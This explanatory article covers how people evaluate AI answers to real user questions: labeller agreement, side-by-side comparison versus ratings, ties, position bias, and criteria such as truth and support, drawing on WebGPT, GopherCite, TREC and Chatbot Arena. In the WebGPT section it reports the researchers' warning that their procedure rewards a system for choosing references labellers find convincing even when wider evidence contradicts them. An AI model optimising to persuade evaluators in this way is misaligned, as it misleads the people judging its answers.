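# Human evaluation of AI answers to real user questions: labeller agreement, preference judgements and how evaluation criteria are fixed

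## What a human evaluation of AI answers consists of

In a human evaluation of AI answers, people read an AI system's answers to a set of questions and judge them by stated criteria. Researchers then combine the judgements into a figure, such as the share of answers that were correct or the share of comparisons that one system won. Labellers, also called annotators, raters, assessors or graders, work from written guidelines that define each criterion and usually give examples. The final figure depends on a series of decisions that headlines rarely mention.

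### One question from start to finish

The test collection in *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has about 16,000 questions, including "How much can I trust Tor?", which came from an online forum. Tor is free software that hides who is browsing the web by passing traffic through a chain of other people's computers. One forum reply recommends Tor, another warns that there are many ways to give away your identity while using it, and another says to use it everywhere except on a connection that people can link to you. The AI models tested in the paper are long out of date, but the procedure is still typical.

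The human evaluation used a sample of 700 questions, 100 from each of seven fields such as finance, technology and biomedicine. Each field therefore counts equally in the overall result, regardless of how often people ask about it.

Suppose the draw picked the Tor question. A search program then found five passages of about 100 words each, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote an answer using only those passages. Its instructions were to say that it could not find an answer if the passages didn't help. A contracted writer had produced the opposing answer by merging the useful fragments of the forum replies into one paragraph. Linguists had checked a tenth of each batch of these paragraphs and sent back any batch in which fewer than 90% passed.

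Labellers saw the question and the two answers, which were shuffled so that neither gained from its position. They did not see the passages, so they judged truth from their own knowledge and the two answers. To handle the resulting doubt, the guidelines set a harsh rule that information counts as untruthful if its truth is hard to determine.

The criteria were helpfulness, truthfulness and completeness, with truthfulness first. Labellers preferred an answer with no untruths to an answer with some. If neither had any, they preferred the one with more useful information. Three labellers judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Without a majority, Han and colleagues recorded a tie, so a tie can mean either that labellers found the answers equal or that each labeller gave a different verdict.

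Labellers preferred GPT-4's answer in 29.9% of comparisons and the human-written one in 59.1%, with 11.0% tied. GPT-4's win rate is 29.9% if ties count for nothing, 35.4% if they count as half a win and 40.9% if they count as a full win. The choice of opponent affects the win rate far more than the treatment of ties. The same GPT-4 answers won 78.1% of the time against a bare list of fragments cut from the replies.

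### Where real questions come from

Forums are a convenient source of questions because people have already replied to them. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used 15,000 questions from r/AskReddit, a section of the discussion site Reddit, and the median question had 14 direct replies. It sampled only from the 25,000 most discussed of about 133,000 posts, so the set over-represents questions that many people enjoy answering.

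The logs of search tools and chatbots hold questions that people typed for their own purposes, but many benchmarks don't use them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tabulated 12 benchmarks for AI systems that write research reports, and only two used real user queries. Experts or language models wrote or selected the questions for most of the others. Mixtures of real and simulated queries are also common. The 491 queries that people checked in *Who's Asking?* (2025) comprised 450 simulated ones, 31 from Reddit and 10 from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

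Questions also come from patient-facing apps. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,035 people in Nepal to put questions to a chatbot, and kept 14,132 queries for analysis. Field workers ran the sessions in groups and explained how to use the tool. Sharma and colleagues warn that this may have influenced what people asked, so questions from real users can still differ in how closely they match what people would ask on their own. Experts can also bring questions from their own work, as some did for Hwang and colleagues.

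Exam questions differ from real user questions because whoever sets them also decides what they mean. Under the grading instructions in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), for example, the grader compares each answer with a single "gold target". If the target is a number, the answer must match it to the last significant figure.

People with a real need often ask ambiguous or incomplete questions. "Tell me about Tesla", an example from *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), might concern the company, its cars or its shares. Other questions don't specify a time, place or scope. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) points out that a system that answers such questions anyway has to make hidden assumptions about what the person wanted. The labeller has to make assumptions too. Evaluators' verdicts on these questions can change once they learn the user's context,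 and *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) discusses this finding for financial queries.

Evaluators may also check whether an answer suits the user's location and is up to date. Under Sharma and colleagues' guidelines, an answer is inappropriate if it recommends a contraceptive that nobody can buy in Nepal, and outdated if it is based on a law that has been replaced. Reference answers can also become outdated. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) had not finished checking whether new legislation had changed the rules behind their reference answers, and they warn that a system could lose marks for stating the current law.

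### Why one reference answer is not enough

A cheaper alternative to human judgement is to write one good answer in advance and have a program measure how closely the AI's answer matches it. This fails on the Tor question. One fragment in the reference material reads "considerably more protection than browsing directly". An answer that Tor "makes you much harder to track than an ordinary browser does" makes much the same point, but the only word the two share is "than".

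Adding reference answers helps less than it seems to, because they can contradict each other. One forum reply to the question of whether English readers will understand the word "schadenfreude" begins with yes, and another begins with no. Han and colleagues found more than 200 questions whose extracted answers included both yes and no. The usual scoring rule scores an answer against the reference it matches best, so an answer can earn credit whether it agrees with the yes or the no.

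Krishnappa and colleagues found that word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer addresses its question. They compared each answer from five small language models with every human reply to the same question and kept the best match. The models scored 21% to 23% on BLEU-1, which is based on shared words. When the answers were shuffled so that each was paired with the wrong question, the score fell only to about 16.6%, which means roughly three quarters of the original score had nothing to do with the question.

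Even a carefully written reference answer cannot cover every acceptable answer to an open question, so a person has to read the AI's answer and judge it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports this limitation even though experienced professionals drafted one reference answer for each of its 62 questions and at least two more experts reviewed it.

### Three formats for a judgement

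In a pass-or-fail judgement, the labeller decides whether an answer meets a criterion, so the result depends on how that criterion is defined. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), an answer passes if it contains at least one of the reference answers. The labeller need not check its other claims unless they are nonsensical enough to spoil the whole answer, so an answer with the right name and three wrong dates would pass. *ragR* (2026) used a stricter design, in which labellers marked each statement in an answer as supported or unsupported by the passages shown, whether or not it was true in general, and judged relevance separately.

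A rating places the answer on a scale. The labellers in *DARC* (2026) scored each answer from 0 to 10 for satisfaction. Ratings record degrees of quality, but one labeller's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

The third format is the side-by-side comparison, as in the Tor example. The labeller sees two answers to one question and says which is better, or that they tie. Labellers can make this choice once overall or repeat it for each criterion. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) does both, with separate verdicts on relevance, truthfulness, overall quality and two other criteria, and a written reason for each. With comparison, labellers don't have to decide what a score of 7 means, and Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, found it more reliable than rating answers singly. However, it doesn't measure how good either answer is, so the better one may still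 be wrong.

The choice of format can also change which system appears best. Nguyen and colleagues had two labellers with legal training judge four systems on 27 questions, once by rating each answer on three criteria and once by ranking the four answers. The system with the best ratings on all three criteria came last in the ranking. Chance may account for some of this, since there were few questions and the gaps were small. The labellers also ranked the answers overall but rated them on particular properties, so the format was not the only difference. Still, a study that used only one of the two methods would not have revealed the conflict between them.

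### Three kinds of labeller

Gienapp and colleagues recruited 420 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform, and collected 47,320 side-by-side judgements from them. Each judgement cost about six cents, or 30 cents for a verdict that pooled five workers. The researchers did not evaluate factual correctness, because that would have required comparing each answer closely with its sources.

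Domain experts can do that kind of checking, but they are expensive. Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, at an average of $31 an hour. The experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports, so one person's ranking cost about $25. This expense is why expert evaluations are often small or have one labeller per answer. Sharma and colleagues, for example, had four health experts for their whole collection and gave each conversation to one of them.

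Crowd workers cannot simply stand in for experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a case in which crowd workers and experts rated the same machine-written summaries. The crowd workers agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations a little above 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.068 with the experts' scores. The gap may be a different size for answers to questions, but the case shows that labellers who agree among themselves can be agreeing on something other than what experts look for.

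Only the person who asked a question knows what they meant by it, and that person usually doesn't judge the answers. The person who asked about Tor, for example, had no part in judging them. Gienapp and colleagues dropped clarity from their criteria because it depends on what the user needed, which nobody had recorded. Hwang and colleagues came closer to the asker's view by having experts judge answers to questions the experts had written themselves. A common compromise is to ask labellers to imagine themselves as the asker. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. Their preferences were somewhat unstable. When they saw 75 of the comparisons again in a later session, they chose the same answer in 68.0% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

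### How often researchers ask people, and about what

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to read the papers, and on a checked sample the models' answers about whether a paper used human evaluation matched those of human readers 90% of the time. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. The share using automated graders, which are language models that judge answers in place of people, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Papers on question answering were about half as likely as other papers to use human evaluation, and many relied on exact matches with a reference answer, the method that works worst on questions like the one about Tor.

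Papers that did use human evaluators most often named fluency as a criterion, followed by relevance to the input, factual truth and correctness. Fluency is of little use for judging current systems, because nearly all of them write well. An answer can be relevant or factually true without being both. Sharma and colleagues counted 62.1% of their chatbot's answers as accurate but only 35.1% as "proper", which meant accurate and also relevant, adequate, in the right language and free of several other faults. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and newer models would do better, but a gap between the two percentages can remain because it comes from the criteria.

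In a hypothetical evaluation, labellers read 100 answers from one system and record whether each one contains a false claim and whether it addresses the question.

| | Addresses the question | Does not address it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| At least one false claim | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

An accurate account of how Tor relays traffic that doesn't say how far to trust it is one of the 10 answers that make no false claim but don't answer the question. "Completely, nobody can ever trace you" is one of the 12 that answer the question but make a false claim. The system's accuracy is 80% if accuracy means making no false claim, 82% if it means answering the question, and 70% if it means both. Each definition is defensible, and a paper could report any of the three figures as accuracy. A rival system with 76 answers that meet both criteria and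 24 that meet neither would score 76% on every definition, which puts it behind the first system on the first two definitions and ahead on the third.

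## Designing a side-by-side comparison

Gienapp and colleagues found side-by-side comparison more reliable than rating answers one at a time. Other studies have tested when that advantage holds and what drawbacks the method has. The meaning of a win rate depends on how researchers design the comparison.

### What comparison gains and loses

The most direct way to test comparisons against ratings is to have the same people judge the same items both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, rated the works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and also compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how well the rankings matched, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for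 comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

Rating scales are also coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for pairs of AI answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, labellers still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But comparison doesn't always help. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), labellers judging the two best translation systems agreed more when they saw the outputs side by side, but the results for other pairs depended on the language.

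Comparisons are also more stable over time. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend. The public records contain no question text, so harder questions could explain part of the rise, but it barely changed when the researchers controlled for language, subject and difficulty. They conclude that people became harder to satisfy. Whether people judge an answer good enough therefore depends partly on when they judge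 it.

The drawback of this stability is that a system could win every comparison without giving an acceptable answer. Arena's "both are bad" button recovers some of the missing information. In the period that Chen and colleagues studied, it received 17.0% of the votes, and ties received 18.7%. In their model of a vote, a visitor presses the button when max(a, b) < r, where a and b are the quality the visitor sees in the two answers and r is the lowest quality the visitor will accept. The button therefore shows only whether the better answer was acceptable, and when a visitor picks a winner, the other answer could be anything from nearly as good to useless.

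Analysts can discard the distinction between a tie and "both are bad" when they score the votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, like a tie, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones affect the ranking equally. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also counts a tie as half a win, but keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome.

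Letting labellers call a tie "equally good" or "equally bad" brings back the problem of personal standards. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three labellers had these options when they compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths, the step-by-step working a model writes to reach an answer. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, but two used "equally bad" 30 times each and the third used it only 18 times.

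### The WebGPT procedure

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations and wrote answers citing them. Current systems are far more capable, but in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe their labelling in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One person asked why we decided that certain words were "bad".

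Labellers received a video, a long instruction document and a seven-step procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it. A flag ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported it is and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
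6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

The comparisons in the last two steps used a five-point scale: A much better, A better, equally good, B better, B much better. For the final rating, labellers were to use their judgement, guided by a rough order of priority. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence and citation errors. Irrelevant information came last, though it could count for more in extreme cases. Under this order, a short answer that is well supported throughout can beat a fuller one that includes an unsupported claim.

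Labellers judged whether claims were supported, without researching whether they were true. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that judging arbitrary claims is difficult and subjective, whereas it is much easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking a claim against a source. Labellers who follow such a procedure should agree more often. DeepMind also had people judge support when it evaluated GopherCite, a 2022 system that quotes its sources.

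However, a claim can have support and still be false. WebGPT was asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed. It replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and it had found a source for this. Step 3 is meant to catch bad sources, but it relies on labellers recognising them. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a system for picking references that labellers will find convincing, even if the wider evidence contradicts them.

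Candidates for the labelling work first did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers read their work. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller. They agreed with the labellers 74% of the time, and the labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If one person chose a tie and the other didn't, that counted as half an agreement, so a labeller who tossed a coin to choose between A and B would score 50%. A different rule for ties would change both agreement rates. The two rates are so close that misunderstood instructions probably don't explain most of the disagreement. If they did, labellers who understood the task as the researchers did should have agreed with the researchers noticeably more often than with other labellers.

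A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the project's 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. The total would have been higher if every step had always been compulsory. For most of the project, labellers had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons and give just the final rating in the rest. Towards the end, they also had to rate unsupported information and coherence every time. Fifty-six contractors took part in the data collection, which included writing answers as well as comparing them, but the five busiest supplied about half of the data.

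### Two designs and two win rates

Nakano and colleagues used this procedure to compare WebGPT's answers with those of people who had used the same web browser and followed very similar criteria. They designed a second comparison for the highest-voted replies on Reddit. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers care about, and that labellers could easily recognise WebGPT's answers because Reddit replies seldom have citations.

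| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Answers by people using the same browser | Highest-voted Reddit replies |
| Labellers | Contractors trained on the detailed guidelines | New contractors who had not seen them |
| Instructions | Seven steps and an order of priority | Brief questions on accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness |
| WebGPT's citations | Shown | Removed |
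| Checking facts | Against the references only | With a search engine, for claims that were not obvious |
| WebGPT's win rate, ties as half | 56% | 69% |

The 56% figure is evidence about whether WebGPT could do a research task as well as a trained person with the same tools, and the 69% figure is evidence about whether a reader without special training would prefer its answer to the forum's best answer. The opponent, labellers, instructions and presentation all differed between the two comparisons, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure how much better the trained writers were than Reddit users.

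Nakano and colleagues consider the first result more meaningful. They argue that without references, labellers struggle to check facts even with a search engine, and that brief instructions leave it unclear which criteria a labeller applied. Removing the citations did not fully disguise WebGPT's answers, because their style still differed from that of Reddit replies. Some Reddit replies contained links that labellers were told not to open, which may have counted against those replies. People also post on ELI5 to get original, simplified explanations, but the researchers did not want answers judged on originality or simplicity. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

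These are good reasons, but the first design favoured WebGPT in a way that the second did not. WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question, and another model picked the one it predicted labellers would like best, while each human writer had one attempt. The selecting model had been trained on earlier comparisons made under the same seven-step procedure, so WebGPT's answers were fitted to this test. The second design used labellers and instructions that had played no part in training, so it is a useful check on the first, even though the answers WebGPT was compared with were probably weaker.

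The short instructions also covered some awkward cases. An answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any point in the previous ten years, so labellers could accept Barack Obama, Donald Trump or Joe Biden as the current US president. If only one answer appeared, labellers rated it from very bad to very good. "Bad" meant about as helpful as no answer, and "very bad" meant worse than no answer. Defining the ratings this way gives labellers a shared reference point for judging an answer on its own.

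### Order, identity and format

People sometimes favour an answer because of where it appears. In August 2009 Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, switched from listing equally scored answers oldest first to listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when the site listed it first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be weaker when there are only two.

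The effect can also favour the second answer. In Wang and colleagues' data, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Labellers may have remembered the later answer better, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order can separate these explanations, because quality is then unrelated to position.

Randomising the order of the answers stops position bias from favouring either system, but it doesn't remove the bias from individual judgements. Suppose labellers would prefer system X 70% of the time on merit, but in one comparison in ten they pick whichever answer comes second. X's win rate is 73% if its answers always come second and 63% if they always come first. With random order it is 68%, which is still slightly closer to 50% than the 70% X would get on merit.

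Hiding which system wrote each answer helps stop judges from favouring a system out of loyalty or because of its reputation. Arena reveals the names only after the vote. But removing names may not be enough, as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Experts compared work by AI models and people without being told which was which. The researchers had removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

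Whether to equalise format depends on whether presentation is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. GDPval left style and content unchanged instead of rewriting everything in one house style. Uniform formatting would have made the source harder to guess, but it would also have removed something the experts cared about. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer at the time, did especially well on document formatting and slide layout. In WebGPT's second design, removing the citations made the comparison with Reddit answers fairer but hid one of the system's main features.

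Length raises the same issue because people tend to prefer longer answers, but shortening answers can cause problems. In a separate test of truthfulness, Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This left 74 answers, about 3%, with no text, which counted as truthful but uninformative. Evaluators can instead leave the answers unchanged and adjust the ratings afterwards. Arena's leaderboard has corrected for style by default since May 2025, and *RSI Arena* uses the same approach.

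### Ties, flags and time

A tie option lets labellers report that they see no difference, but it also lets them avoid hard comparisons. Wang and colleagues left it out to discourage labellers from staying neutral and to make them look closely at small differences. Their labellers chose among six degrees of preference or said that neither response was valid. When the researchers averaged the verdicts, 22% of tasks still came out as ties, with an average of zero, because the labellers had disagreed. The researchers dropped those tasks from their training data.

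How often people declare a tie depends on what they are judging. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two unnamed models at once and compare them on several dimensions. Only 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Many ordinary conversations probably give people little evidence about a model's ethics. Without the option of a tie, many of the participants' verdicts on that dimension would have been close to guesses.

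Ties are also more common when two systems are close in quality, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found in Arena data. Leaving ties out therefore makes systems look easier to tell apart than they are. If system A wins 45 comparisons, B wins 35 and 20 are tied, A's win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win and 56.3% when ties are left out.

Labellers also need a way to flag questions that make no sense, or they have to invent a verdict. But a flag is also a quick way to avoid a difficult question, and Nakano and colleagues eventually removed theirs because they felt labellers were overusing it. The instructions for their second design kept a checkbox for questions that made no sense and told labellers to use it sparingly. If a question was ambiguous, labellers were to judge the answers by its most likely reading. Wang and colleagues let labellers skip tasks they could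 not rate effectively. Skipping can make the remaining judgements more reliable, but it changes which questions the final score covers.

The time a labeller needs depends on the task and the guidelines. WebGPT's ten minutes allowed for checking claims against references, while the experts in *GDPval* took more than an hour per comparison because the material could include spreadsheets, slides and many reference files. On public websites, visitors can vote without reading, so *SlopBench* (2026), which asks them to pick the sloppier of two pieces of AI writing, enforces a minimum reading time. Extra time does not guarantee agreement, however. The experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, close to the figure for WebGPT's labellers, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

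### Judging one criterion at a time

WebGPT's labellers had to combine several criteria into one verdict. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) told their labellers to judge one named criterion and ignore everything else. The labellers compared customer-service conversations between an AI agent and a simulated customer, which were longer and more varied than single answers. The criteria were friendliness, communication clarity and task resolution, and each definition also specified what to leave out. Friendliness, for example, concerned the agent's manner and not whether it solved the problem, so a conversation that failed at its task could still win on friendliness.

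Labellers chose the better conversation and then gave their confidence as 0 for a guess, 50 for leaning one way or 100 for certain. Ties were not allowed, so labellers who could not separate the two had to pick one and enter 0. Researchers can later treat these guesses as ties, give them less weight or leave them out. The instructions suggested about a minute per pair and warned that too much thought might hurt. Supporting documents, such as the policy the agent had to follow, stayed closed unless a labeller opened them.

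Six people from the researchers' own company judged 150 pairs, with three people on each pair. On average, two labellers agreed 67.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Chang and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was higher when all three labellers said they were certain, with an alpha of 0.545 on those 41 pairs and 0.270 on the other 109.

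Some criteria remained hard to judge even when labellers considered only one at a time. The researchers had created each pair by instructing the agent to do better on the criterion in one conversation than in the other. The majority of labellers picked the intended winner in 45 of 50 pairs for friendliness, but in only 34 of 50 for task resolution and 31 of 50 for clarity. The labellers were not necessarily wrong in the remaining pairs, because the agent may not have followed its instructions in some of them.

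Separate verdicts on each criterion show why one system lost, which a single overall preference does not. But they leave open how much each criterion should count. If one agent is friendlier and the other solves more problems, whoever uses the results has to decide which is better. WebGPT's guidelines instead gave labellers a rough order of priority for such decisions.

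## What counts as answering the question

Judging one criterion at a time works only if the criteria are distinct, and "it answers the question" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the answer addresses what the person asked, is true, is supported by the evidence shown with it, or is complete. Two labellers with different meanings in mind can label the same answer differently even if they agree on every fact about it.

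### Four properties

Suppose someone asks, "What causes ringworm, and can I catch it from my cat?" The system shows its answer next to a passage from a pet-care website: "Ringworm is a fungal infection that people can catch from cats. Only children get it." The first sentence is true, but the second is false because adults get ringworm too.

| Answer | Addresses the question | True | Supported by the passage | Complete |
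|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A tiny worm under the skin causes it." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Doctors treat ringworm with antifungal cream." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Only children get ringworm." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "A worm causes it, and cats can't pass it on." | Yes | No | No | Yes |

"A fungus causes it, and yes, you can catch it from a cat" passes all four tests. The last answer in the table passes two, because an answer that covers every part of a question also addresses it. The other three properties can each occur alone.

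Relevance and completeness are hard to separate. The first answer covers the cause but not the cat. One labeller might say that it addresses the question incompletely, and another that a partial answer doesn't address the question at all. Both readings are reasonable, so the guidelines have to specify which one to use.

### Labels for short factual answers

The question-answering evaluations at TREC, a workshop series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began in 1999. By 2002 they had a four-label scheme, which Voorhees sets out in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003). Systems had to answer 500 questions from the logs of two search engines, using about a million news articles. For each question, a system returned one short answer and the article it came from, and a labeller chose one of these labels:

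- Wrong: the answer is incorrect or doesn't respond to the question.
- Unsupported: the answer is correct, but the article doesn't back it up.
- Inexact: the answer is correct and supported, but the text includes more than the answer or leaves part of it out.
- Correct: the text is exactly a correct answer, and the article supports it.

Only answers given the last label earned credit. The scheme distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether it is supported, but it uses "wrong" for both false and irrelevant answers, and "inexact" for answers that contain too much or too little.

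The organisers introduced the inexact label because labellers had previously accepted almost any snippet that contained the answer. When asked which US river people call the Big Muddy, one system had earned credit for a jumble of fragments that included "Mud Island", "Mississippi" and "Memphis". Under the new guidelines, "Mississippi river" was exact enough, but adding a justification, even a good one, made an answer inexact. Most answers from current chatbots would be inexact under this rule, because chatbots tend to explain their answers.

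*Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) gives an example of a correct but unsupported answer. The question was who the first black heavyweight champion was, and the answer was Jack Johnson. The article given as the source mentioned Johnson as an African-American heavyweight who had been allowed to compete for the title, but it didn't say he was the first to win it, so a reader could not have checked the answer from that article.

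Requiring each answer to have a supporting article can change a system's score considerably. Some systems found their answers on the web and then searched the news collection for an article that supported them. One such system could not find a supporting article for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. Ignoring support would raise its score by about a third, for example from 75 correct answers to 100.

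An article can also support an answer but be wrong itself, as the pet-care website was wrong about children. In 2006 the TREC organisers began to distinguish "globally correct" answers, which were correct given the whole collection, from "locally correct" ones, which were correct only given the article the system had cited (Dang, Lin and Kelly, 2006, *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*).

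Labellers disagreed even when they had four defined labels and the answers were only a few words long. In 2002, three labellers judged each of 15,948 answers and disagreed on 11.8% of them. That rate looks low because most of the answers were obviously wrong. The labellers disagreed on half of the 3,725 answers that at least one of them rated better than "wrong". About a third of all the disagreements were between "correct" and "inexact". When the question was who Tom Cruise was married to, for example, some labellers accepted "Kidman" and others wanted her first name as well. Voorhees calls exactness "essentially a personal opinion" and notes that similar differences had appeared in the first TREC evaluation.

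### Questions with more than one reading

The TREC labels are based on the assumption that everyone reads a question in the same way. Google's *Natural Questions* (2019), a collection of queries people typed into its search engine, allowed for some doubt. Labellers looked for answers in Wikipedia, and experts rated a sample of those answers as correct, correct but debatable, or wrong. An answer was "correct but debatable" if it would satisfy one reasonable person but another could reasonably question it.

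In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) investigated how often such questions have several readings. In a version of the collection limited to short answers, two labellers gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time. Answers had to match exactly, so some of the mismatches were only differences in wording, but they attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous questions. They had crowd workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of the questions. More than half of the questions in the development and test portions had more than one answer. In the training portion, where only one worker looked at each question, the share was 47%, probably because a single worker misses some readings.

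The ambiguity in many of these questions is easy to miss. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A question about Clay Matthews's career sacks in American football could refer to either of two players with that name. People who ask who sings a song may want the group or the lead singer. Workers often found the second reading only after searching, and a labeller who compares an answer with a single reference answer may never find it.

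The effect on measured accuracy can be large. Suppose half the questions in a test have two equally good readings, and the reference answer covers only one of them. A system that never makes a factual mistake but picks a reading at random would be marked correct on all the clear questions and half the ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 75%.

The best response to an ambiguous question may be to ask what the person meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask. The 575 ambiguous questions it took from AmbigQA had about 4.3 readings each, so listing every answer would often be tedious. But if labellers can only mark a response correct or wrong, a system gets no credit for asking and full marks for a lucky guess.

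### GopherCite: plausible and supported

DeepMind's GopherCite answered questions with a claim and a verbatim quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), labellers judged each answer on two properties. An answer was plausible if it was "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". Answers failed if they were off-topic or incoherent, or did not clearly make sense as a reply. An answer was supported if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Labellers were to reject answers they knew to be false or would need more information to believe.

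Two of GopherCite's answers show the difference between a plausible answer and a supported one. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it said that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. A web page stated this almost word for word, so the answer was supported, but labellers marked it implausible because it explained nothing. Asked for the day on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a date in 1977. The reply was plausible, but the verse it quoted contained no date and so did not support it.

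Neither definition mentions completeness, so a reply that answers only half the question could meet both. The test of support also depends on what a labeller already knows. A passage about "the Bard's *Hamlet*" will convince most English readers that Shakespeare wrote the play, but not someone who has never heard the nickname.

The researchers chose labellers by having candidates do the task and comparing the results with their own. Candidates who agreed with the researchers on 85% of a set of test items joined the pool that supplied all the training data. The 85% figure measures agreement on which of two answers was preferred, but the main results rest on judgements of plausibility and support. It is therefore only indirect evidence that labellers applied the definitions of those two terms as the researchers intended.

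Labellers judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of questions from Natural Questions and 67% of those from ELI5, the Reddit forum that WebGPT's developers also used. The 90% confidence intervals were about ±6 and ±7 percentage points. The reference answers from Natural Questions, shown with the Wikipedia paragraphs that contained them, scored 83.5%. Labellers therefore rejected about one in six answers that the dataset treats as correct, and GopherCite was close to the practical ceiling on those questions. Both GopherCite figures are probably slightly too high, because each comes from the best of several versions that the researchers tried.

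These percentages cover only a small selection of questions. Menick and colleagues first removed questions from Natural Questions that overlapped with training data or lacked a full reference answer, which left 307. Labellers could skip questions, and the researchers kept only the 115 for which every system in the comparison had at least one judged answer. On ELI5, they first excluded questions whose top Reddit reply had no link, and applying the same rule then reduced 150 questions to 121.

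Using the same questions for every system makes the comparison fair, but the score may not hold for the questions that dropped out. GopherCite gave good answers to about 92 of the 115. If it had done so for only half of the other 192, its score on all 307 would have been 61%. Many questions may have dropped out by chance, since one missing judgement for one system was enough to remove a question. But if labellers tended to skip questions they found difficult, the published 80% is too high for the full set.

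### Why supported answers did badly on TruthfulQA

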